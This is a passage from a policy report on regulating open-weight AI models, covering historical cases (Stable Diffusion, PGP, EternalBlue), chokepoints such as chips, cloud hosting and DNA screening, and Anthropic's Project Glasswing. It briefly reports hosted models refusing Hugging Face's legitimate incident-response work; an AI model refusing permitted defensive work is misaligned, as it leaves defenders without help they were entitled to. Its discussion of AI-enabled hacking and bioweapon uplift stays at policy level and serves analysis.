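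| Who gains more from open models | Defenders | Depends on the field; possibly attackers |
| Mandatory tests before release | No proposal | Required for all sufficiently capable models |

Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips or cloud services needed to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories' best example is from software security, where Hugging Face used an open model after the July attack. Amodei's is from biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon fairly quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Wide access could favour defenders in software and attackers in biology. If so, a developer should not publish a model capable in both fields merely because it helps software defenders.

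The letter argues mainly against prohibition, so it does not really answer the case for mandatory testing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a harm counts as demonstrated only after someone has been hurt, protection would come too late for weights that are already public. If a dangerous laboratory result is enough, the signatories could accept much of what Amodei proposes.

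Amodei's proposal also has a gap, because a test protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. Kimi K3 went through government testing before its weights were public, with no visible effect on the release. In an essay published before the June order, Amodei argued that governments should have the power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, but an American law of that kind would not bind Moonshot. The July reply accepts that effective testing would have to be global and include China. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Cooperation is more plausible on pandemics, which threaten every country, than on hacking, where a government may benefit from its rivals' weaknesses.

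## Older technologies that could not be recalled: image generators, encryption and leaked hacking tools

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only in July 2026, so nobody knows yet how governments will cope with such a model in the long run. They have longer experience with three technologies that nobody could recall: an open image generator, an encryption program and a hacking tool leaked from an intelligence agency. Governments mostly focused on people they could still reach, with mixed results.

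### Stable Diffusion

In the spring of 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a hosted model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company admitted users from a waiting list, blocked sexual content and restricted pictures of real people. On August 22, 2022, the British company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that could do much the same on a gaming computer. No law prevented the release. OpenAI's limits still applied to DALL-E 2, but people who disliked them could now use Stable Diffusion instead.

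Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, which users could easily remove, and a licence that forbade exploiting children, though Stability AI could not monitor how people used the model. In November 2022 the company released a second version, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Many users complained and kept using the older one. In August 2024 Runway, another company involved in the project, deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other people's copies stayed in use.

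Users also fine-tuned the model to depict particular people, which takes few pictures and little computing and produces a small add-on file that is easy to share. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted, on Hugging Face and a site called Civitai, almost 35,000 downloadable variants that depict identifiable people. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. The variants were built on Stable Diffusion or a newer open model, Flux. Download counts don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual, but many of the variants' descriptions indicated that they were meant for making sexual images.

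The gravest use of image generators is making sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such material and works to have it removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that offenders prefer open models, which they can run offline and without moderation. Some of their forums advise against hosted models or ban people who use them, because a host might trace the activity. In 2025 the foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

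The increase has continued. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, which is 2.8 times the half-year average for 2025. These figures exclude videos, so they cannot be compared with the total of 8,029.

The foundation counts only what its analysts find, and they cannot see private computers or encrypted exchanges. Some AI-generated abuse also comes from hosted models rather than open ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's hosted model Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Hosting the model did not prevent this, but it allowed xAI to restrict the feature in January.

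### Laws aimed at the people who adapt and use the model

British law already banned making, possessing or sharing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, but it was legal to own a model fine-tuned to produce them. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders selling such models at a profit and cites a web page linking to models depicting 128 named victims.

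Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A thing can be a program, a file or a service. Because the offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do, a general image generator remains legal even though a user could misuse it. The factsheet says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

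This narrow wording lets the police act when they find an adapted model on a seized computer, without having to prove which images its owner made with it.

Hosting sites have a reason to cooperate. A site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it on finding out. Once somebody reports the file, the site loses this protection unless it acts, which makes the work of groups like the Internet Watch Foundation more useful.

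American law concentrates on publishing images. The Take It Down Act, signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic fakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act does not forbid sharing the model that made the images, or making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

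Going further may be difficult in the United States. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, no federal law explicitly bans tools for generating child abuse images. A district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated material, though not its production.

Britain has also added laws on fake intimate images of adults. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force an offence of creating or requesting them. A section titled *Purported intimate image generators* covers people who make or supply the tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) contains guidance for the police on that section. A briefing from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), describes a 48-hour removal duty like the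 American one, with criminal liability for individuals who fail to comply.

| Measure | Conduct it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying tools for child abuse images | Became law on April 29, 2026; still not in force in the official text of August 25 |
| UK, fake images of adults | Creating them or asking someone to create them | In force since February 6, 2026 |
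| UK, tools for fake intimate images | Making or supplying them | Law passed; police guidance issued on October 15, 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | Publishing intimate images without consent | In force since May 19, 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, platforms' duty | Failing to remove images within 48 hours | In force since May 19, 2026 |
| EU child sexual abuse directive, revised | Would cover making, fine-tuning, possessing and sharing models | Under negotiation in March 2026 |

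### Early evidence on these laws

The British offence was not yet in force in the first half of 2026, so the rise in abuse images during that period does not mean that it has failed. The American removal duty applied for only the last six weeks of the period. It also concerns the spread of images, while the foundation's figures mostly reflect how many images people make and share.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* says that 420 reports from children to the foundation's removal service in the first half of 2026 included images the child believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. AI may not explain the whole increase, because some of these fakes were made with ordinary editing software and more children may have learned of the service.

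Enforcement may be the weak point, because a new offence deters few people if they do not expect the police to pursue it. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, says conviction rates for all intimate image offences are "woefully low" and wants mandatory training for police and prosecutors.

Hosting sites can act faster. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models depicting identifiable people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) predicted that this would take down all 35,000 variants in the study it describes. But in July the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face.

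The British Act also helps with models that are not public yet. Somebody who tests whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does. The Act lets ministers authorise organisations to carry out such tests, so that a developer can learn of the danger before publishing the weights. Stable Diffusion's developers had also overlooked a danger in the training data. Stanford researchers found in 2023 that the LAION-5B collection, part of which the developers had used, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. LAION took the collection offline, but this did not change the models already trained on it.

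### PGP and the export of encryption

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and the software they could easily sell abroad was usually limited to 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 university computers to try enough of them to break a test message in three and a half hours. At the same speed, a 128-bit key would take about 10^23 years.

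Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, in June 1991. He hurried the release because the Senate was considering a bill that said communications companies should let the government read messages. Others posted the program on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies.

The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether this counted as an illegal export. Prosecutors closed it about three years later, in January 1996, without charging anyone. By then, convicting Zimmermann could not have retrieved PGP. The question of what counts as exporting software came up again in the 2026 order against Anthropic.

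The rules also treated the same information differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department let people export a cryptography textbook containing printed source code, but refused permission for a disk with the same code on it. So PGP's supporters printed its source code as books, sent them abroad legally, and had volunteers scan the pages back into computers.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the rules violated freedom of speech. They reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that officials could delay or refuse a licence without clear limits or court review. The court later withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's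 case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the free speech question.

The case matters for any American requirement to get a licence before publishing model weights, but it would not settle a legal challenge to one. The judges stressed that their ruling concerned source code, which people read, and did not cover all software. Weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument, so their publisher would have a weaker claim. Still, a licensing law with clear standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would be easier to defend than one that leaves everything to an official's judgement.

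### Why the controls loosened, and what replaced them

Foreign competition weakened the controls as much as the lawsuits did. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales because foreign customers bought strong encryption elsewhere. In January 2000, the government let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single review. People who published source code openly only had to notify the government.

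The export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption somewhat. Anyone determined enough could get PGP, but in the 1990s many foreign users of American browsers had only weak encryption because the standard version came with nothing stronger. This probably made their messages easier for intelligence agencies to read. An access rule can therefore slow ordinary use for years after skilled people have found a way around it.

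The delay weakened security even after the law changed, because companies had built the weak "export-grade" option into web software and often left it there. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers, such as criminals or foreign spies, could trick many websites and browsers into using this option, which the US government had once required for exports.

The US government also tried to introduce encryption that it could open. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls, with federal agencies keeping copies of the keys. Hardly anyone wanted the chip when they could choose encryption without a government key, a researcher found a way around the key-holding system in 1994, and the plan collapsed.

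Other methods relied on companies and people that governments could compel or influence. A 1994 American law made telephone companies build their networks so that the police could tap them, but did not make them decrypt messages for which only the customer had the key. A British law of 2000 lets the authorities demand a suspect's key, and anyone who refuses can be imprisoned. According to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the NSA, the main American signals intelligence agency, was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products.

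Police also attacked the devices and services that criminals used. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised crime, and read its users' messages. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 6,558 resulting arrests worldwide by June 2023. The investigators had found a place where they could read the messages unencrypted, but encryption was still available to criminals.

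For a long time, encryption hindered ordinary policing less than officials had feared. US courts reported that state investigators encountered it in 41 wiretaps in 2013 and could not read the messages in nine. The figure excludes cases where the police did not bother to seek a wiretap, and strong encryption has since become standard in messaging apps. Encryption now also hides some of the child abuse material that the Internet Watch Foundation tries to find. But it protects bank payments, medical records and dissidents, so the failure to keep it from the public also had large benefits.

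### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had obtained the tool. The US government had an internal procedure for deciding whether to report such flaws or keep them for its own use, and officials who kept one were assuming that no one else would get it.

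Defenders had a short head start in this case:

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the repair |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft publishes a repair for the versions of Windows it still supports | 0 |
| April 14 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| May 12 | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, spreads worldwide | 59 |
| June 27 | NotPetya, a destructive program, spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

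After the leak, any government or criminal with the necessary skill could use a tool that one agency had kept to itself. A later leak similarly made Meta's first LLaMA model available to everyone.

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries, according to Europol. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, estimated that the NHS cancelled over 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, most of it for repairing and restoring computer systems.

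Worldwide estimates are much rougher. Cyence, a company that models cyber risks for insurers, put WannaCry's total cost at up to $4 billion. Wired magazine reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion for NotPetya. EternalBlue did not cause all of that damage, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach patched machines.

WannaCry might have done more damage if Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, had not noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, which turned out to stop most of the spread within hours. Defenders can't count on attackers leaving such a weakness in their own program.

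### Having a repair and installing it

The National Audit Office found that every NHS organisation WannaCry infected was running either unpatched Windows or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected machines used Windows 7, for which the patch had been free since March. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told trusts to install it in March and again in April, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

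Negligence only partly explains why hospitals are slow to install updates. They must first test whether an update will break the software they depend on, and some scanners contain a Windows computer that only the manufacturer may change. A hospital trust with few technicians has to handle updates while treating patients.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of installation matters. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the repair every h days, the share still vulnerable after t days is 2^(−t/h). When h is 30, about 26% are still vulnerable after 59 days. Another month's head start would reduce this to 13%, while installing repairs twice as fast would reduce it to under 7% without any extra delay. In practice, the last machines take longer to repair because nobody maintains them, so a longer wait would help even less than the formula suggests.

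Governments changed the rules for several of the parties involved. In November 2017 the White House published the criteria agencies use to decide whether to disclose a software flaw. The US government charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018, though it had little hope of a trial. Britain gave the NHS more money for security and moved it to a newer version of Windows. Since 2021 US federal agencies have had to fix flaws on an official list of those already used by attackers, normally by a set deadline.

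That last rule applies to whoever runs the vulnerable machine, so it does not depend on controlling the hacking tool, and an inspector can check compliance. But it does not cover private owners, and many of them never acted. Two years after WannaCry, TechCrunch reported that up to 1.7 million machines connected to the internet were still vulnerable to the leaked NSA tools.

### How far these cases apply to AI models

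The three technologies differ from one another, and from a capable open-weight model, in ways that affect what a government can afford to get wrong:

| Technology | Main harm | Defence when it became public | What a user needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Severe harm to individuals, repeated many times | Removing images after they appear | A gaming computer and little skill |
| PGP | Crimes that are harder to investigate | Other ways to get evidence | An ordinary computer and some patience |
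| EternalBlue | Billions of dollars of damage and disrupted hospitals | A free repair, which many had not installed | Skill in building an attack, but little hardware |

None of the three could have killed thousands of people at once, so governments had time to learn from the harm they did cause. Britain passed its law on abuse-image generators three years and eight months after Stable Diffusion's release. The US government took more than eight years after PGP's release to abandon most of its encryption controls. People were harmed during the delay over Stable Diffusion, but legislators also learned something useful each year. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the first such misuse could be a disaster, before governments had a chance to learn from smaller ones.

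EternalBlue is also an easier problem for defenders than a model that is good at hacking. Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue used, which made the tool useless against updated machines. A model that finds new flaws still works after any one patch. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but each one adds to the patches that hospitals have to install.

In other respects, the cases may make language models look more dangerous than they are. Stable Diffusion produces the harmful image itself, but someone who learns from a language model how to grow a virus must still do laboratory work that can fail and buy supplies from companies that may refuse to sell them. The harm from releasing a model therefore depends on how much of the task it can complete.

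Famous cases are not a fair sample either. People remember PGP because the attempt to contain it failed publicly. Technologies that stayed secret, or that nobody bothered to copy, get less attention. It is also hard to know what would have happened without a particular release. If Stable Diffusion had not been released, another developer might have published a similar image generator a few months later.

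The largest models differ from all three older technologies in the hardware they need. PGP ran on computers people already owned, so a government had no supplier to regulate. Most people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on a hosting company, which a government can regulate. Smaller models run at home, as Stable Diffusion did in 2022, so a government has about as little ability to control their use as it had with PGP.

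## Measures that still work after release: chips, hosting, suppliers and defence

Nobody can recall a published model, but its users may still need chips, a rented data centre, a download site or a DNA supplier. Governments can regulate all of these, and they can also help potential victims fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Companies and officials who had no part in releasing the model do most of this work.

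### Chip exports

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is a better target than the weights. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) notes that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Customs officers can keep chips from a buyer by seizing the shipment, but a buyer needs only one copy of a file to get through.

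Export controls on chips depend on chipmakers, their resellers and export officials to make them work. When the US government rescinded its January 2025 rule on AI exports, it issued guidance on how companies can keep controlled chips from reaching forbidden buyers, according to the National Law Review. Smugglers still get chips into China. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei calls the smuggling rampant, but he also thinks China makes too few chips to build better models than the United States without American ones. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that the controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

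The delay caused by chip controls matters most for the next model, because a developer with fewer chips takes longer to train it and anyone waiting for its weights waits longer too. Once the weights are public, chip controls mainly limit how many copies a large organisation can run at once, and they barely affect a gang that needs one copy. Kimi K3's weights fit on 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which are much easier to smuggle than the thousands needed to train a leading model.

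Export controls also don't reach anyone who already lives in the exporting country. Just Security published the objection that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse. The objection applies equally to chips, because an American criminal can buy a graphics card in a shop.

### Rented computing

Most people who want to run a very large model rent the machines. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for their customers can monitor requests and close accounts. Others rent out bare machines and usually cannot see what their customers do with them, so they have to rely on checking who their customers are. Hospitals and banks pay for this privacy. These companies can still switch off a customer's machines if the police or a victim reports an attack, which restores a little of the power to withdraw a model, though only from that customer.

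*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so American rules could reach most large users. The rescinded rule reached some of them. It in effect restricted American companies from selling certain cloud services to Chinese customers, by presuming that those services would lead to an illegal export of controlled models. According to the National Law Review, the loophole has reopened, so a Chinese company that is barred from buying an advanced chip may be able to rent one.

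Small criminal users are harder to pick out. If a gang rents 18 chips to run Kimi K3 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, it pays $54 an hour, or about $39,000 for a month of continuous use. A rule that made cloud companies investigate customers who spend over $100,000 a month would miss the gang. A threshold low enough to catch it would also cover many ordinary software firms.

Criminals can get around customer checks by using front companies, stolen identities or foreign hosts. There is little public evidence on how often the checks stop the misuse of AI, though they at least give the police a name and a payment record. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that people in this debate overstate the long-term importance of denying chips and give too little attention to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools.

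Cloud checks can limit access to any one capability only temporarily. Open models match the best hosted ones after roughly 4 to 7 months, and Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on a single consumer chip do so within about a year. Cloud checks are therefore the main obstacle for the roughly 5 to 8 months in between, after which a determined user can run such a model at home. Long hacking operations may take longer to move to home computers, because they need a faster and more persistent model.

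### Download sites and bans on foreign models

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, tell users where it came from, or restrict who may download it. In the essay *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert proposes giving these sites duties over these three things because the sites control them.

Finding a forbidden model is harder than removing it. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A site can compute a fingerprint of a forbidden file and block any upload that matches. But changing one of the model's billions of weights gives the file a new fingerprint, and the model works just as well. The site therefore has to measure how similar each upload is to the forbidden model, or wait for someone to report a copy.

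In the summer of 2026, some American officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A bank would obey such a ban because it could lose its licence, but a ransomware gang already breaks more serious laws, may be based in another country, and can download a model from a foreign site and run it on its own machines. The ban would therefore leave about as many criminals with these models as before.

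A ban would also take the model away from defenders. Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after hosted models refused the work. Under a ban, it would have had to find another model during the emergency.

A ban might serve other purposes, such as protecting a ministry from hidden faults in a foreign model or from dependence on a foreign supplier. Those dangers affect the organisation that uses the model, so a rule for that organisation makes sense. Also banning American companies from hosting Chinese models would inconvenience some criminals, but it would push them towards foreign hosts and private machines, where no American company could notice them. So a ban on domestic use would probably fail Buytaert's test that a restriction must meaningfully reduce the danger.

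Hedlin instead wants the US government to fund American competitors to Chinese models. It would promise developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This could give hospitals and companies a safer model to build on. It would do less to stop attackers, who can choose the least safe model available.

### Screening orders for DNA

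Someone who learns from a model how to build a virus still needs the material. Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA from specialised companies. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces ordered for about $100,000. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. These checks work equally well whichever AI model the customer consulted, if any.

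Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. A 2024 US framework added some pressure by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise the framework.

Tests of screening have had mixed results. In work made public in 2024, MIT researchers used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise the corresponding DNA. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening software can therefore be repaired, provided that someone keeps testing it and every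 supplier installs the new version.

The system's protection depends largely on its weakest supplier. If each of 38 suppliers independently catches a dangerous order 95% of the time, an attacker who tries them all has an 86% chance of getting at least one order through (1 − 0.95^38). If suppliers warn one another about refused orders, the attacker may get only a few tries, so sharing refusals could help more than slightly improving each filter. Attackers could also avoid suppliers by using a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA, or by obtaining a natural sample.

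Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that regulations meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be raising the risk of such weapons. They wrote after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had disclosed, between June and August 2025, that their models often showed more biological expertise than human experts.

### Criminal law and liability

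Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses, so the release of a model does not weaken the law against it. But offenders are hard to find and bring to court, and foreign states and their employees are mostly beyond the reach of prosecutors. A model that lets one person attack a thousand companies also leaves the same number of investigators with more cases.

Liability works better on businesses than on criminals because, as Shavell's analysis implies, it depends on defendants whom a court can find and who can pay. Buytaert points out that whoever builds a product on an open-weight model decides what data the product can reach, which actions need human approval and what the system records. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's files because its builder gave it needless permissions, the hospital can sue the builder, even if nobody could hold the model's developer responsible.

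Buytaert compares this layered approach to the rules on drink-driving. American states set alcohol limits for drivers, and many also hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk person who then hurts someone. The comparison fits companies that run open models for customers better than it fits those that only offer the models for download. A company running a model can see suspicious requests, much as a bartender can see a drunk customer, while the operator of a download site can see only that someone took a file.

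This difference matters for the American proposals, mentioned in a September Lawfare article, to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hosts would have a reason to watch their customers if they were liable for ignoring clear signs of an attack. But if they were liable for any harm at all, they would have a reason to drop the models instead, and criminals would move to hosts that watch less.

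### Preparing during the capability lag

These chokepoints slow some attackers and help catch others, but none of them stops a capability from spreading. Falling costs make that spread hard to police, so Helen Toner wants governments to focus less on stopping it and more on making society more resilient during the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability becomes common.

Bernardi and colleagues describe how society can use such a period to identify and assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. For hacking, the time could go into fixing software, separating critical systems from the internet and practising recovery from backups. AISI also describes the lag in hacking skills as time to prepare, and notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

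This approach still needs rules on unreleased models, because defenders cannot start preparing until someone tells them what is coming. A safety test of the most advanced hosted model can give that warning, even if it cannot stop another developer from publishing an equally capable model six months later. The approach also relies on people other than AI developers, such as hospitals' staff, and a hospital may get the warning but have too few staff to act on it.

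### What early access to Mythos Preview achieved

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large test of this idea. On April 7, 2026, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations responsible for important software, but did not release it to the public. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in roughly the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

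The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July. More than 33,000 flaws were rated high or critical, a count that includes those from separate open-source scans. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

Most public figures on repairs concern open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, who had patched 75. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none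 of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check its claims.

Anthropic has good reason to withhold details, since describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Instead, Anthropic (2026) publishes a fingerprint computed from the full description of each finding. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check whether the company has altered the text. This proves what Anthropic wrote and when, but not that the flaw was serious.

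Repairs still lagged far behind in the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public record for open-source software:

| Open-source findings | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, including unchecked ones | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
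| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Anthropic had reported 5,083 flaws to maintainers, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, and the record marked about 4% of them as fixed, according to figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). This is a fairer comparison than the one made by VulnCheck, a security company. VulnCheck compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings, which makes the record look worse than it is because most of those findings were unchecked candidates. The record is probably also incomplete, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic.

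Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had not yet decided on nine. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are real, but this figure covers only findings that outside security firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates as real. VulnCheck links the curl reports to a newer tool that leaves the checking to volunteer maintainers instead of security firms, so both figures can be accurate.

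VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Perhaps the rest were of little use to attackers, or perhaps defenders fixed them in time. The count alone does not show whether the head start worked or the danger was exaggerated.

Companies that own their code can patch it much faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Open-source projects are mainly short of people to check reports and write fixes. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million for open-source security, in credits for using its models. The credits will help to the extent that a model can take over the checking, but they can't pay for a volunteer to take time off from another job.

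Anthropic also widened access without giving everyone the same powers. Some security products now run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask the model for an attack program. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of direct access for defenders whose identity it has checked. On 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards on Opus 5.5 blocked every attempt by an ordinary user, 46 at the lowest of these levels and none at the middle level, which is for authorised attack testing.

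### Whether open models have caught up with Mythos Preview

By early December 2026, eight months after Glasswing began, open-weight models had come close to Mythos Preview on some measures but had not clearly matched it. In July, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company attack once, but it built no complete browser exploit in the same evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI. In October, Barry still placed the best open model slightly below GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Mythos Preview.

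Defenders therefore had about three months before an open model could sometimes break into a weakly defended network, and probably more than eight months before one could match Mythos Preview at building exploits. AISI describes a rapid advance in the best hosted models since April, so defenders now have to prepare for abilities that Mythos Preview lacked.

The number of flaws being discovered also strains security teams. In late October 2026, so many critical flaws became public, including one in the software-development platform GitLab, that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also sees overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working. Every published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes delays in installing the fix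 more dangerous.

### Defences that fit within the lag and defences that do not

AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months is roughly 120 to 210 days. Some defences take less time than that, and others take much more:

| Defence | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found | Two weeks on average |
| Usual wait after a patch before publishing details of the flaw | About 45 days |
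| Patching flaws that attackers already exploit | Typically three months |
| Authorising a first Covid-19 vaccine after scientists published the virus's genome | Almost 11 months |
| Fully vaccinating about half the world against Covid-19 | About two years |

The two-week average comes from Anthropic's May report. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws. The average covers only finished repairs, so the slow ones were still missing. The three-month figure comes from the credit-rating company Moody's, whose findings Poireault's magazine reported in October.

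Even a defence that is ready within the lag may not reach everyone. Suppose a patch is ready after 14 days and half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive it every 90 days (treating Moody's figure as a halving time). If an open model that can find the flaw appears after 120 days, 44% of the machines are still vulnerable. If it appears after 210 days, 22% are. Halving the installation time to 45 days would cut these shares to about 20% and 5%. At the short end of the lag, installing patches twice as fast would protect about as many machines as delaying the open model by three more months.

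This calculation assumes that someone acts on the flaw at once. By October 8, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software, or roughly 1,000 a month since April. At that pace, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years. Reviewers can start with the most dangerous ones, but for many of the others, defence is slower than spread even in software, where repairs are easiest.

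Vaccines are a much harder case. Amodei fears that attackers will outpace defenders in biology, and argues that defence takes years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that rushed Covid-19 vaccines into production. Before Covid-19, the fastest vaccine to be developed, for mumps, had taken about four years.

CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine research, wants to have a new vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of identifying a threat. That would fit within the lag, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and health workers would have to give them. Vaccine developers may also have to start later than software companies, which can repair a flaw before anyone attacks it. A vaccine developer usually has to know which virus to protect against, and may learn this only after an attack has begun.

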